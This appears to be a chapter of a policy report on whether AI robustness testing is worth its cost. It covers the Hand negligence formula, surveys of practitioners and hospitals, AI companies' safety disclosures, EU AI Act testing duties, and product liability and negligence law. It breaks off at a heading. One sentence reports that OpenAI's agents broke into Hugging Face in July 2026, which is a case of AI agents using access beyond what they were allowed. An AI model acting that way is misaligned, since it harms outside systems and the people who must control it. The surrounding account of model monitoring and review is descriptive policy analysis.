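Judging whether a test's price is justified requires comparing it with the harm the test could prevent. The American judge Learned Hand (1947) made this kind of comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. The barge had broken loose and been holed by a tanker's propeller. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been ashore since the previous evening and nobody noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless to leave the barge unattended.

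Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L.

The court found that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He counted more than money as a burden, writing that the barge must not become the attendant's prison.

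Few precautions remove a risk completely. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* therefore treats P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, likewise compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it removes. This is called the marginal form of the formula, and it suits testing because the practical question is usually whether to run one more test.

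A test prevents no harm by itself. It has to find a fault, and then somebody has to fix it. One more test is therefore justified if

C < F × R × H,

where C is the cost of the test, F the chance that it finds a fault the earlier tests missed, R the chance that the repair works, and H the harm that a successful repair avoids.

### Two hypothetical cases

In an invented example, a developer suspects a fault that would make an extra 0.1 percent of a system's decisions wrong, and each wrong decision does $500 of harm. A $60,000 test has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault, and a repair works 80 percent of the time.

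| | Large system | Small system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra wrong decisions | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm from the fault | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected saving from the test (harm × 0.5 × 0.8) | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the test | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Justified? | Yes | No |

The test breaks even at 300,000 decisions, counting only those the system would make before somebody noticed the fault without the test. If complaints would reveal the fault after 100,000 decisions, the test would save only $20,000, which is less than its price. A full calculation would also include the developer's 50 percent chance of having to pay for an attempted repair. If the attempt costs $100,000, this adds $50,000 to the expected cost, but the large system's test is still justified.

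The owner of the small system may still owe some testing. A $200 test with only a 10 percent chance of finding the same fault would be worth running, because it would save an expected $400.

The developer can also use the formula to decide when to stop testing. Suppose the 50 percent comes from a 62.5 percent chance that the fault exists and an 80 percent chance that the test detects an existing fault. If the large system passes, the chance that it has the fault falls to 25 percent. A second test of a different design, equally good and equally expensive, would then save an expected $80,000, so it is still worth its $60,000 cost. If the system passes again, the chance falls to about 6 percent and a third test would save an expected $20,000, so the developer should stop after two. The second test has to be different because repeating the first might miss the same fault for the same reason.

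### Unknown probabilities

Developers rarely know these probabilities. Two years after the barge case, Hand's court, the Second Circuit, said in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that attempts to quantify the factors were "illusory" and useful at most for showing which factor decides a case.

That is still useful, because the developer can work out how high the chance of finding the fault must be to justify the test, without estimating the chance itself. For the large system, the $60,000 test is justified if the chance is above 15 percent, and people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree that it is higher than that. For the small system, no chance is high enough, because even certain detection would save only $4,000. But the test would be justified for 10,000 decisions if each wrong decision did more than $15,000 of harm, as a missed cancer easily could.

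Whoever estimates the costs and benefits of testing may have an interest in the result. A developer that doesn't want to test can assume that faults are unlikely, and without testing it will find little evidence to the contrary. Developers should therefore write down their assumptions before deciding how much to test, so that a customer or regulator can challenge them. A cheap pilot test can also replace the worst guesses with data.

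Expected cost also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A certain loss of $500,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500 million have the same expected cost, but the second could bankrupt the developer. Markovits points out in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* that the standard formula leaves out this spread of possible losses, so some people are excused for rejecting precautions that were worth taking. For rare disasters, a developer should be willing to spend more than the formula calls for.

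### Harm to other people

The formula counts harm to everyone, so the large system's owner should run the test even if it expects to pay for so little of the harm that testing would lose it money. The small system's owner does nothing wrong under the formula by skipping the test, yet ten people lose $500 each so that the owner can save $60,000. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* is about such risks, which count as reasonable but fall on others. The owner could compensate all ten people for $5,000, a twelfth of the price of the test, but only if it knows who they are. An owner that skips an expensive test should therefore at least give people an easy way to appeal.

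It may also matter how the harm is distributed. Suppose the small system makes one decision for each of 10,000 customers, and all ten extra mistakes fall among the 20 who write in a dialect. Each of the 20 then has an even chance of losing $500. The test and repair would reduce each one's expected loss by $100, or $2,000 in total, which is far below the test's $60,000 cost. But if the owner spread that cost over all its customers, each would pay $6. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* observes that people rarely explain why the totals should be compared when there are other ways to compare interests. If we compare one person's burden with another's, the $6 each customer pays is small next to the $100 reduction in expected loss for each of the 20.

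Relying only on comparisons between individuals also leads to odd results. With ten million customers, it would justify spending $60 million, or $6 per customer, to save 20 people $100 each. A reasonable compromise is to require a minimum level of performance for every group and use the totals to decide on testing beyond that.

### Rights

It is hard to decide what price the formula should put on the construction worker's wrongful arrest. Any figure would also imply that enough savings elsewhere could make such arrests acceptable. *Sleight of Hand*, a critique of the formula, accepts that it is often sensible to consider costs, probabilities and the size of an injury when choosing precautions, but denies that they define due care.

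Cost still matters when someone chooses how to protect a right. An Arabic speaker could have checked the caption for the Israeli police in less than a minute, without a $60,000 test of the translator. When no affordable test or human check can protect people's rights, the organisation should not use the system for that decision.

### Risk tiers

Nobody can do this calculation for every AI product, and many of the inputs would be guesses. A cruder substitute is risk tiers, where a regulator sorts systems by how much harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the more dangerous ones. Renda and colleagues describe an early example in Canada's rules for automated government decisions. They also describe a German commission's proposal for five risk levels, with a full or partial ban on systems at the highest level.

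The European Commission considered requirements for all AI systems but chose to impose them only on high-risk uses, which it expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total. Developers of other systems would have no compulsory compliance costs beyond those of minimal transparency duties. Businesses and public authorities mostly supported this limit, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to oppose it.

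The hypothetical cases show a weakness of tiers based only on use. The two systems do the same job and have the same fault, but the $60,000 test makes sense only for the larger one. A rule could address this by basing the amount of testing on both the number of decisions and the harm each could do. The number of employees is a poor substitute for the number of decisions, because a company of ten people can sell software that affects millions. The Commission gave this reason for not exempting small companies from the high-risk rules.

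Paperwork makes up most of small companies' estimated costs, and the 2026 amendment reduces some of it. White & Case reports that the amendment gives smaller companies simpler documentation and proportionate quality management duties, but leaves many substantive requirements in place.

### Sharing the cost

Thirty small deployers of the same model could also share the cost of a single test. If each makes 10,000 decisions and expects the test to save it $2,000, a $60,000 test breaks even, and it would save money overall if more deployers joined. This works only if they all face the same fault, such as errors on common misspellings.

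Shared software also saves money. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do scientific research, runs on Inspect, a free testing framework from the AI Security Institute. *AstaBench* also calculates costs in a standard way, which should help prevent errors like the elevenfold one.

Testers could save more money if they published their detailed results. Hugging Face complains that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark because earlier testers published only a final score. It recommends a common format that records every answer and the settings used, so the next team can spend its money on new variations. This would particularly help outside evaluators, since a single full PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500.

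Sharing a test adds some costs, because someone has to keep some of the questions secret and continue writing new ones. Each of the thirty deployers would also prefer that the others pay. A developer that sells to all thirty can avoid that problem by running the test itself and adding $2,000 to each customer's bill.

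## How much testing is done without a legal requirement

A developer with thirty customers has a business reason to run such a test, because a bad failure could drive all of them away. If self-interest and professional custom already produced enough testing, there would be little need for a law. Evidence of how much testing they produce comes from interviews with practitioners, documents that AI companies publish, and surveys of US hospitals.

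### What practitioners said up to 2024

*A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 interview and survey studies of people who build products with machine learning. The studies report 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, though seven give no number and some people may have taken part more than once. According to the summary, practitioners consider testing and monitoring models in live use important but difficult, and it is "often not done".

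That last finding comes from only five of the 50 papers, and it counts papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't show what share of companies skip these tests. The summary is more useful for the reasons practitioners gave. In 19 papers, they said models are hard to test because nobody has specified what the model should do. Since no model is always right, they struggled to decide how many and what kinds of mistakes to accept. Test data that match real use are expensive to collect and label. For robustness in particular, some practitioners had no concrete method, while others had several measures but no agreement on which to use.

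Testing in live use takes a long time, and the results depend on how users behave as well as on the model. Eight papers attributed the neglect of qualities such as fairness and safety to a lack of incentives, resources or education. Some teams waited for customers to complain about unfairness instead of looking for it.

Some of these reasons are weaker now. Programs can generate many of the test variants, and Romanou and colleagues' typo tests take minutes. But a program can't decide which mistakes are acceptable, and deciding that was the most common difficulty.

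Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assurance for Artificial Intelligence*, asked 15 practitioners in four countries to rate 11 qualities of an AI system from 1 (not important) to 5 (critically important). Correctness ranked first, robustness fifth and fairness last. The individual ratings listed in the paper have medians of 5 for correctness and 3 for robustness, but the paper reports 4 and 2, apparently because its chart starts the scale at 0. Robustness was therefore moderately important to these practitioners, more important than the published median suggests. The researchers found the interviewees through personal contacts, networking events and referrals, so the ratings may not be typical of the industry.

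Interviewees cared more about robustness when their data changed quickly. One interviewee, who looked for security flaws in Python code, rated robustness 5 because the flaws of 2023 differed noticeably from those of 2022. Another, who gathered business information from a fixed set of websites, rated it 1 because the models rarely received unfamiliar data.

It makes sense to test less when inputs are stable, but practitioners may misjudge how stable they are. Wang and colleagues attribute one fraud specialist's middling rating to the stability of financial data, yet elsewhere in the paper the same specialist says that fraud methods are constantly evolving. A team that neither tests nor monitors its model could easily miss these changes.

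### What AI companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent AI agents as of the end of 2025. It found published capability test scores for nine of them. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

Only four agents had their own system card, a report on a system's abilities, risks and tests. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the other agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety tests of those models, but those tests do not cover the complete agent.

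Developers disclosed the least about agents sold to businesses, with 66 percent of the safety information missing, compared with 44 percent for chat agents. HubSpot, which sells business software, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gave no method or results. Developers of business platforms also tend to leave safeguards to their customers, who then need to know what the developer tested but usually can't find out.

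Developers may have run tests that they did not publish. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries in the index, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. Suppose that 50 out of 100 developers test their agents and 20 of those publish the results. Of the 80 that publish nothing, 30 have run tests. Publishing nothing is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that a developer did not test. The index also covers safety in general, so a published result may not be about typos or dialects.

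The largest AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the range was from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Most companies made almost no commitment to look for risks they had not already listed. They also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which would make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company had broken a commitment.

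The exact scores depend on criteria that the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Comparing companies is more informative. A company that matched its best competitor's commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. At least one company has already made each of these commitments, so the others can't easily argue that they are impractical.

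### OpenAI's stated practice

OpenAI has described its own checks in more detail since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides them into three stages. During research, the company keeps models in isolated computing environments. It tests whether a model behaves as intended and monitors it closely when staff use it. At public release, it adds protections against misuse. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

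OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The company said some structured safety documentation should still be required before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues.

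This is the company's own account of its practice, and it came after a serious incident. It shows that a developer can review models before release without waiting for a regulator to design the procedure. But the reviews concern dangerous behaviour and misuse. A school that buys an essay scorer built on an OpenAI model can't infer from these reviews that the scorer handles dialect spelling fairly.

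Not all of this practice is voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its safety work aligns with new requirements in California and the European Union, and said that some of its internal practices go further than the law. Outsiders cannot easily tell which tests the company would drop if those laws were repealed.

### Testing in US hospitals

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys US hospitals about their information technology, including predictive models such as those that estimate a patient's risk of readmission. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that in 2023, 61 percent of the hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. The figures usually quoted for 2024 are 82 percent for accuracy and 74 percent for bias.

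That looks like a huge improvement in one year, but most of it comes from a change in what the figures count. The 2023 figures cover hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, while the 2024 figures include those that had tested only a few. With the same count in both years, the rise is much smaller:

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
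| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models in use | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored most or all models in use | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that test any models hardly changed. Those that test seem to be covering more of their models, but the size of the increase is uncertain. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed the same 2024 survey with a slightly broader group of hospitals and found that 66 percent had tested most or all models for accuracy and 53 percent for bias. Only 58 percent of hospitals responded in 2023 and 51 percent in 2024, and they were not all the same hospitals. The analysts adjusted for features such as size and location,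 but hospitals that test their models may also be more willing to answer questions about testing.

Some hospitals may have tested their clinical tools for bias because of a federal rule strengthening protections against discrimination in health care, which could explain part of the increase in bias testing. The US health department announced the rule on 26 April 2024, and the survey ran from that month until September. The rule is unlikely to explain the whole increase, since accuracy testing rose too. The survey did not include a question about motives, so how much of the testing was voluntary is unknown.

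### Which hospitals test least

The gap between independent hospitals and members of hospital groups is much larger than the gap between small and large hospitals. These figures for 2024 count hospitals that tested or monitored most or all of their models:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
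| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Rural hospitals also tested less. By the same count, 60 percent had tested for accuracy and 50 percent for bias, compared with 75 percent and 61 percent of urban hospitals.

The gap between independent hospitals and group members has widened. The figure for accuracy rose by 10 points from 2023 among group members and fell from 44 to 41 percent among independent hospitals, though that fall is small enough to be due to chance. Independent hospitals expose fewer patients to untested models than these figures suggest, because only 37 percent of them used predictive AI, compared with 86 percent of group members.

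Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, which asked whether anyone had evaluated the hospital's models using data from "your hospital or health system". If a group of twelve hospitals tests a model at one of them, all twelve can truthfully answer yes, but an independent hospital can do so only if the model was tested on its own patients. A test elsewhere in the group can be a poor substitute for a local one, since the accuracy of Epic's deterioration index varied considerably across seven hospitals in one study.

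Money and expertise probably explain much of the rest. McDill quotes Paige Nong, who led the 2023 study, as saying that many better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them. Hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may be designed for very different patients. This explanation fits the pattern of which hospitals test, but it is an inference, because the survey did not ask hospitals why they had not tested.

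The three kinds of testing also tend to occur together. Everson and colleagues found that 47 percent of hospitals did all three for most or all of their models, and 33 percent did none of them that consistently. If the three decisions had been independent, about 18 percent would have done all three and 8 percent none. One explanation is that hospitals need a capable team to do much testing, and those that have one do all three kinds. Another is that some respondents simply gave the same answer to all three questions.

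Making someone accountable for evaluating models apparently does not ensure that the work gets done. Only 3 percent of hospitals said none of the listed people or committees was accountable for it, and 74 percent named more than one. Yet 15 percent could not say what share of their models had been tested for accuracy, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

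Self-interest does not always lead hospitals to test before they adopt a new tool. By 2024, 32 percent of hospitals had built generative AI, which drafts text such as messages and clinical notes, into their health records. Of the hospitals that used predictive models but did none of the three kinds of testing consistently, 28 percent were already using generative AI. Adoption varied widely by supplier, with 49 percent of Epic's customers having adopted it, compared with 16 percent of Oracle's. Everson and colleagues suggest that adoption may depend more on the supplier and on money than on a hospital's ability to check the tools. If so, many patients depend mainly on the supplier's tests.

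### What a "yes" means

The survey did not cover how many patients a test included, when it took place or what it found, so a hospital that compared a model's predictions with the outcomes of 20 patients could give the same answer as one that ran a silent trial on thousands. Hospitals also did not have to say who ran the test, so a supplier's test on the hospital's data could count.

A hospital could also answer "yes" because it tests its models for accuracy and bias and monitors them in use, without having checked how they handle some changes in conditions, such as a late laboratory result or a new scanner.

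A "yes" also doesn't mean that the hospital acted on the result. A hospital could have tested Epic's first sepsis model thoroughly, found that it missed most cases, and kept using it. The survey would still have counted that hospital as having tested its model for accuracy. A more informative question would be what the hospital changed after its most recent test.

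## What the law requires, and of whom

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires every developer to test for robustness. The EU's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems from December 2027, and it puts most of the work on the developer, which it calls the provider. In the United States, robustness testing usually becomes a legal question when an injured person sues a developer or deployer for negligence. American makers of medical devices also have to satisfy a federal agency.

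### What the AI Act requires of developers

The main duty to test is in Article 9, on risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the current text, the developer of a high-risk system, such as software that marks students' exams, has to take four steps and repeat them for as long as the system exists:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
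2. Estimate how serious these risks are, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Add any risks that come to light once the system is in use.
4. Take measures against the risks until what remains is acceptable.

Article 9 requires the developer to test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The developer must define these before testing, so it can't relax them after a bad result. But the article sets no numbers. The developer of an essay scorer might decide that spelling variants may change at most 1 mark in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 trials with no changed marks to support. Another developer could set its limit at 1 in 100 and stop after 300 such trials, and a regulator might not object until students had received their marks.

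Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It would cover the risk that a scorer misreads dialect spelling, but probably not the risk that a school has too few teachers to check the marks.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with it. Taken literally, the second requirement would oblige a developer to keep testing long after the cost exceeded any harm that testing could prevent. "Appropriate" suggests a limit, but the article does not specify what that limit is.

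Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity. A medical image that an attacker had altered would therefore be a security problem, while a colloquial greeting that confuses a translation system would be a robustness problem. A developer of a high-risk system has to consider both, so its defences against attackers don't excuse a failure on ordinary dialect.

The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the developer to have a documented quality management system, including procedures for testing and validation before, during and after development. The full clause, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also requires the developer to specify how often it will carry them out. Smaller companies may do this on a smaller scale, but under the 2026 amendment to the Act they must still keep the rigour that compliance requires.

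Article 72 requires the developer to monitor a system after release. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, an online copy of part of the Act, defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to find out whether the developer needs to correct or prevent something immediately. Under Article 9, the developer must include what it learns in its risk assessment. A company whose essay scorer did badly with a new group of students would have to reconsider its tests, even if the scorer had passed all of them before release.

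### Who checks the developer

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the developer checks its own compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the kinds of system that outside assessors can apply to certify. The only stand-alone systems on the list are biometric ones, such as face recognition. The developer of an essay-scoring system can therefore choose the tests, run them and judge the results.

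Outside assessors have a larger role when AI is built into products, because some product laws already require them. A manufacturer can still sometimes avoid an outside assessment by following official technical standards, if those standards cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The amendment gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the main responsibility for supervising many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order access to a system, inspect the company's premises and appoint independent experts and auditors. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation faces penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. Outsiders could get access that a company might otherwise deny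 them, but only if the office appoints them.

### What technical standards have yet to define

An "appropriate level" of robustness has little meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how the Act turns some of its "ethical principles" into binding requirements for high-risk systems.

The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. If a developer follows a standard the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, regulators presume that the developer meets the requirements the standard covers. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't have to set a pass mark.

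The first draft AI Act standard to reach public consultation, prEN 18286, covers quality management. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft turns Article 17 into controls a company can put in place and audit. According to VDE, a German engineering association, these controls include procedures for verification, validation and managing changes. For a system that keeps learning, the company also has to document and control planned changes.

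Such a standard can make a company test regularly and keep proper records, but the company could still choose the wrong test. A developer could repeat its typo test every month, file every result and never discover that its scorer misreads sentences by second-language speakers.

A general standard cannot list every relevant variation, but it could require developers to justify the variations they choose, report worst-case as well as average results, and run enough trials to support the failure rate they claim. Specialists in each field could then add tests and limits for that field.

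### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Deployers have a much lighter duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. They must also keep its logs for at least six months, report risks and incidents, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

None of these duties expressly requires local validation before a system goes into use. The closest is paragraph 4 of *Article 26*, which requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital might therefore have to check that its scans are of the kind the model was built for, but it could do so without comparing the model's predictions with its patients' outcomes.

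Deployers also monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If the instructions call for a silent trial and monthly accuracy checks, a hospital has to carry them out. If they only vaguely recommend watching for errors, the hospital can do very little and still comply. The developer can therefore considerably influence how much its customers test, although it may worry that demanding instructions will drive them to a competitor.

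The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Stanford's auditors could not retrieve past scores from Epic's model, and a duty to keep logs would help if the logs included the scores. But the model predicted deaths within a year, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would lose the predictions before it could compare them with a full year of outcomes.

The European Union's amended Act makes one kind of local test easier. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to detect and correct harmful bias when other data is inadequate. They must limit access to the data, protect it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. However, the amendment states that this permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias, so under this provision a hospital that suspects its model does worse for an ethnic minority may choose not to investigate.

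### When a deployer takes over the developer's duties

A deployer can become the provider under the law, for example by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A school that sets up a general chatbot to mark exams could become responsible for the risk assessment and testing that the Act requires of providers, though few schools have anyone who could do this work.

The European Union's amendment requires the original developer to provide enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. This would help the school, which would otherwise have to find the chatbot's weaknesses by itself.

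But the original developer can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many developers will probably do this, since it takes almost no effort. The school could still run typo and paraphrase tests, which need only an ordinary account, but it would have no right to the developer's records of failures. A sensible school would treat this restriction as a reason not to use the chatbot for exams.

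A company that builds an essay scorer on someone else's model is in a better position, because it and its supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The amendment makes breaches of both duties punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are free and open-source.

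### Why the EU postponed the rules

The amendment delayed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new dates also apply to deployers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

The EU's main reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. It argued that complying without standards would cost developers much more, and that countries might interpret the rules differently. The argument has some merit. A developer that guessed in 2026 what "appropriate" robustness meant might have had to repeat its tests once a standard appeared, and in some countries no authority could have answered its questions.

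The delay still leaves people without protection they would otherwise have had. The amendment's preamble says that simplification should not reduce protection, but the rule will not help a student whose exam is marked by a computer before it starts in December 2027. The lack of standards is also a weak reason to postpone all of Article 9, because the article lets developers set their own thresholds. A developer can test whether misspellings change the marks its system gives without a European standard. The EU could have started the duty to run and record such tests on time and postponed the formal compliance checks.

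The delay matters more because a system that reaches the market before the new dates is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so once a company has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling identical ones. An essay scorer that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold to private schools for years without meeting Article 9. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

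This rule gives developers a reason to release systems early and then avoid changing them. A developer that discovers a serious weakness in 2028 may hesitate to redesign the system, because a significant change would make all the high-risk rules apply. The exemption saves the cost of reassessing systems that work well, but an unchanged system may become less accurate as its inputs change.

Guidance on monitoring will also arrive late. The Commission dropped its plan for a compulsory template and now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template. That deadline leaves developers of stand-alone systems three months to use them before their rules apply.

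### When software injures someone in the EU

A separate law, the EU's new product liability directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), covers compensation for harm caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect or than the law required, and that the defect caused their injury. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

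Manufacturers can often escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a diagnostic model becomes dangerous after an update, its developer can't rely on the tests it ran on the earlier version.

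A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although individual countries can restrict this defence. The manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. If a well-known test would have revealed that a medical chatbot misreads common misspellings of drug names, its developer cannot use the defence just because it skipped the test. It is harder to say whether the defence should cover a failure that only several million trials would reveal, because someone could have discovered it in principle, but perhaps not at any reasonable cost.

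Some of these cases may be decided on the basis of test records. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses an order to disclose relevant evidence, or if the victim shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. Once the high-risk rules apply, a developer that ignored Article 9 could therefore find it harder to defend itself against a claim for damages.

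The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination alone. A patient injured by a faulty model could have a claim, but a student who only loses marks would have to rely on a different law.

### Negligence in the United States

An injured American can sue for negligence, which is a matter of state law and varies somewhat between states. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out what the victim has to prove:

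- **Duty.** The defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Courts usually accept this easily, but some might reject it for distant victims of a free AI service.
- **Breach.** The defendant was less careful than the law requires.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the carelessness, and its general kind was foreseeable.
- **Injury.** The victim suffered actual harm, usually to body or property.

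A developer that skips every test is not liable for negligence until its system injures someone. Many of the harms that robustness tests are meant to detect may never count as injuries, since courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss and restrict those for emotional distress. Negligence law therefore gives developers a strong reason to test surgical robots but a much weaker one to test essay scorers.

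Causation is a particular problem when the complaint is about a missing test. The victim has to show that it is more than 50 percent likely that the test would have prevented the injury. Suppose the skipped test detects a fault like this one 80 percent of the time, and repairs work 80 percent of the time. Since the fault has already injured someone, there is no doubt that it existed, so the chance that testing would have prevented the injury is

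0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The victim would succeed on these figures. If the test detects such faults only 60 percent of the time, the victim's figure falls to 0.48 and the victim could lose, even though the test might have been well worth its price. But perhaps a careful developer would have run two such tests. If they were independent, the probability that at least one would have detected the fault is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and the victim's figure would rise to 0.67. A real court would hear experts argue about the same question instead of multiplying probabilities.

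Foreseeability is less of an obstacle. Choi explains that the exact way an injury happens doesn't matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. Blaming the model's unpredictability is also a poor defence, because the developer chose to release an unpredictable system without proper controls. A developer has a better argument if somebody else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour.

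Deployers can be negligent too. A hospital might be at fault for using a model carelessly even if the developer had tested it well. Neither could necessarily avoid liability by blaming the other, since an injury can have several causes.

### Reasonable care or customary care

Whether a missing test counts as a breach depends on the standard of care, which is ordinarily reasonable care. That standard concerns what people should do, not merely what they usually do. Learned Hand applied this idea in *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932. The crews of two tugs had missed storm warnings because they had no working radio receivers, and the tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but Hand's court held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately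 decide what care requires.

Choi likewise warns AI developers that following industry standards is not enough if the whole industry takes too few precautions. Anyone who builds models, including an unpaid hobbyist, would have to know the techniques that a reasonably prudent developer knows, but would not have to use research that is not yet well established in practice.

This divides robustness tests fairly sensibly. Typo and paraphrase tests cost little to run, and researchers have proposed them since the 1980s. A jury could reasonably expect the developer of a medical chatbot to run them, even if its competitors did not. The 2026 methods for estimating very rare failures are too new to expect of everyone, especially since researchers have tried them mostly on small models.

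The alternative is customary care, the standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. Professionals are liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field, and they may follow a minority school of thought where there are several. Choi thinks this standard arguably suits AI better, because methods change quickly and differ between companies and uses. Experts would have to testify in court about what developers do, which would make good practice more visible. Courts could still punish practices so bad that nobody needs an expert to recognise them.

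A standard based on custom may require very little. Practitioners in many interview studies said that testing in live use is important but often not done. If that is the custom, a developer could skip such tests and still meet the standard. The tug owner would have had a much better defence if the court had judged him by custom alone.

Developers may yet agree on better practices, since they use similar techniques and relatively few companies build the leading models. But as Choi points out, the National Institute of Standards and Technology admits in its risk management framework to a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". American courts face the same gap as Europe's standards writers. Deferring to customary care makes most sense where experts disagree, such as over the best way to estimate a one-in-a-million failure. Custom is a weak reason to excuse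 a developer for omitting a cheap test that nobody thinks is useless.

A statute could settle some of these questions. If a law required a particular test and a developer skipped it, a court could treat this as proof of unreasonable conduct. Complying with an official standard would help a developer's defence but would not guarantee its success.

### What the lawsuits have established

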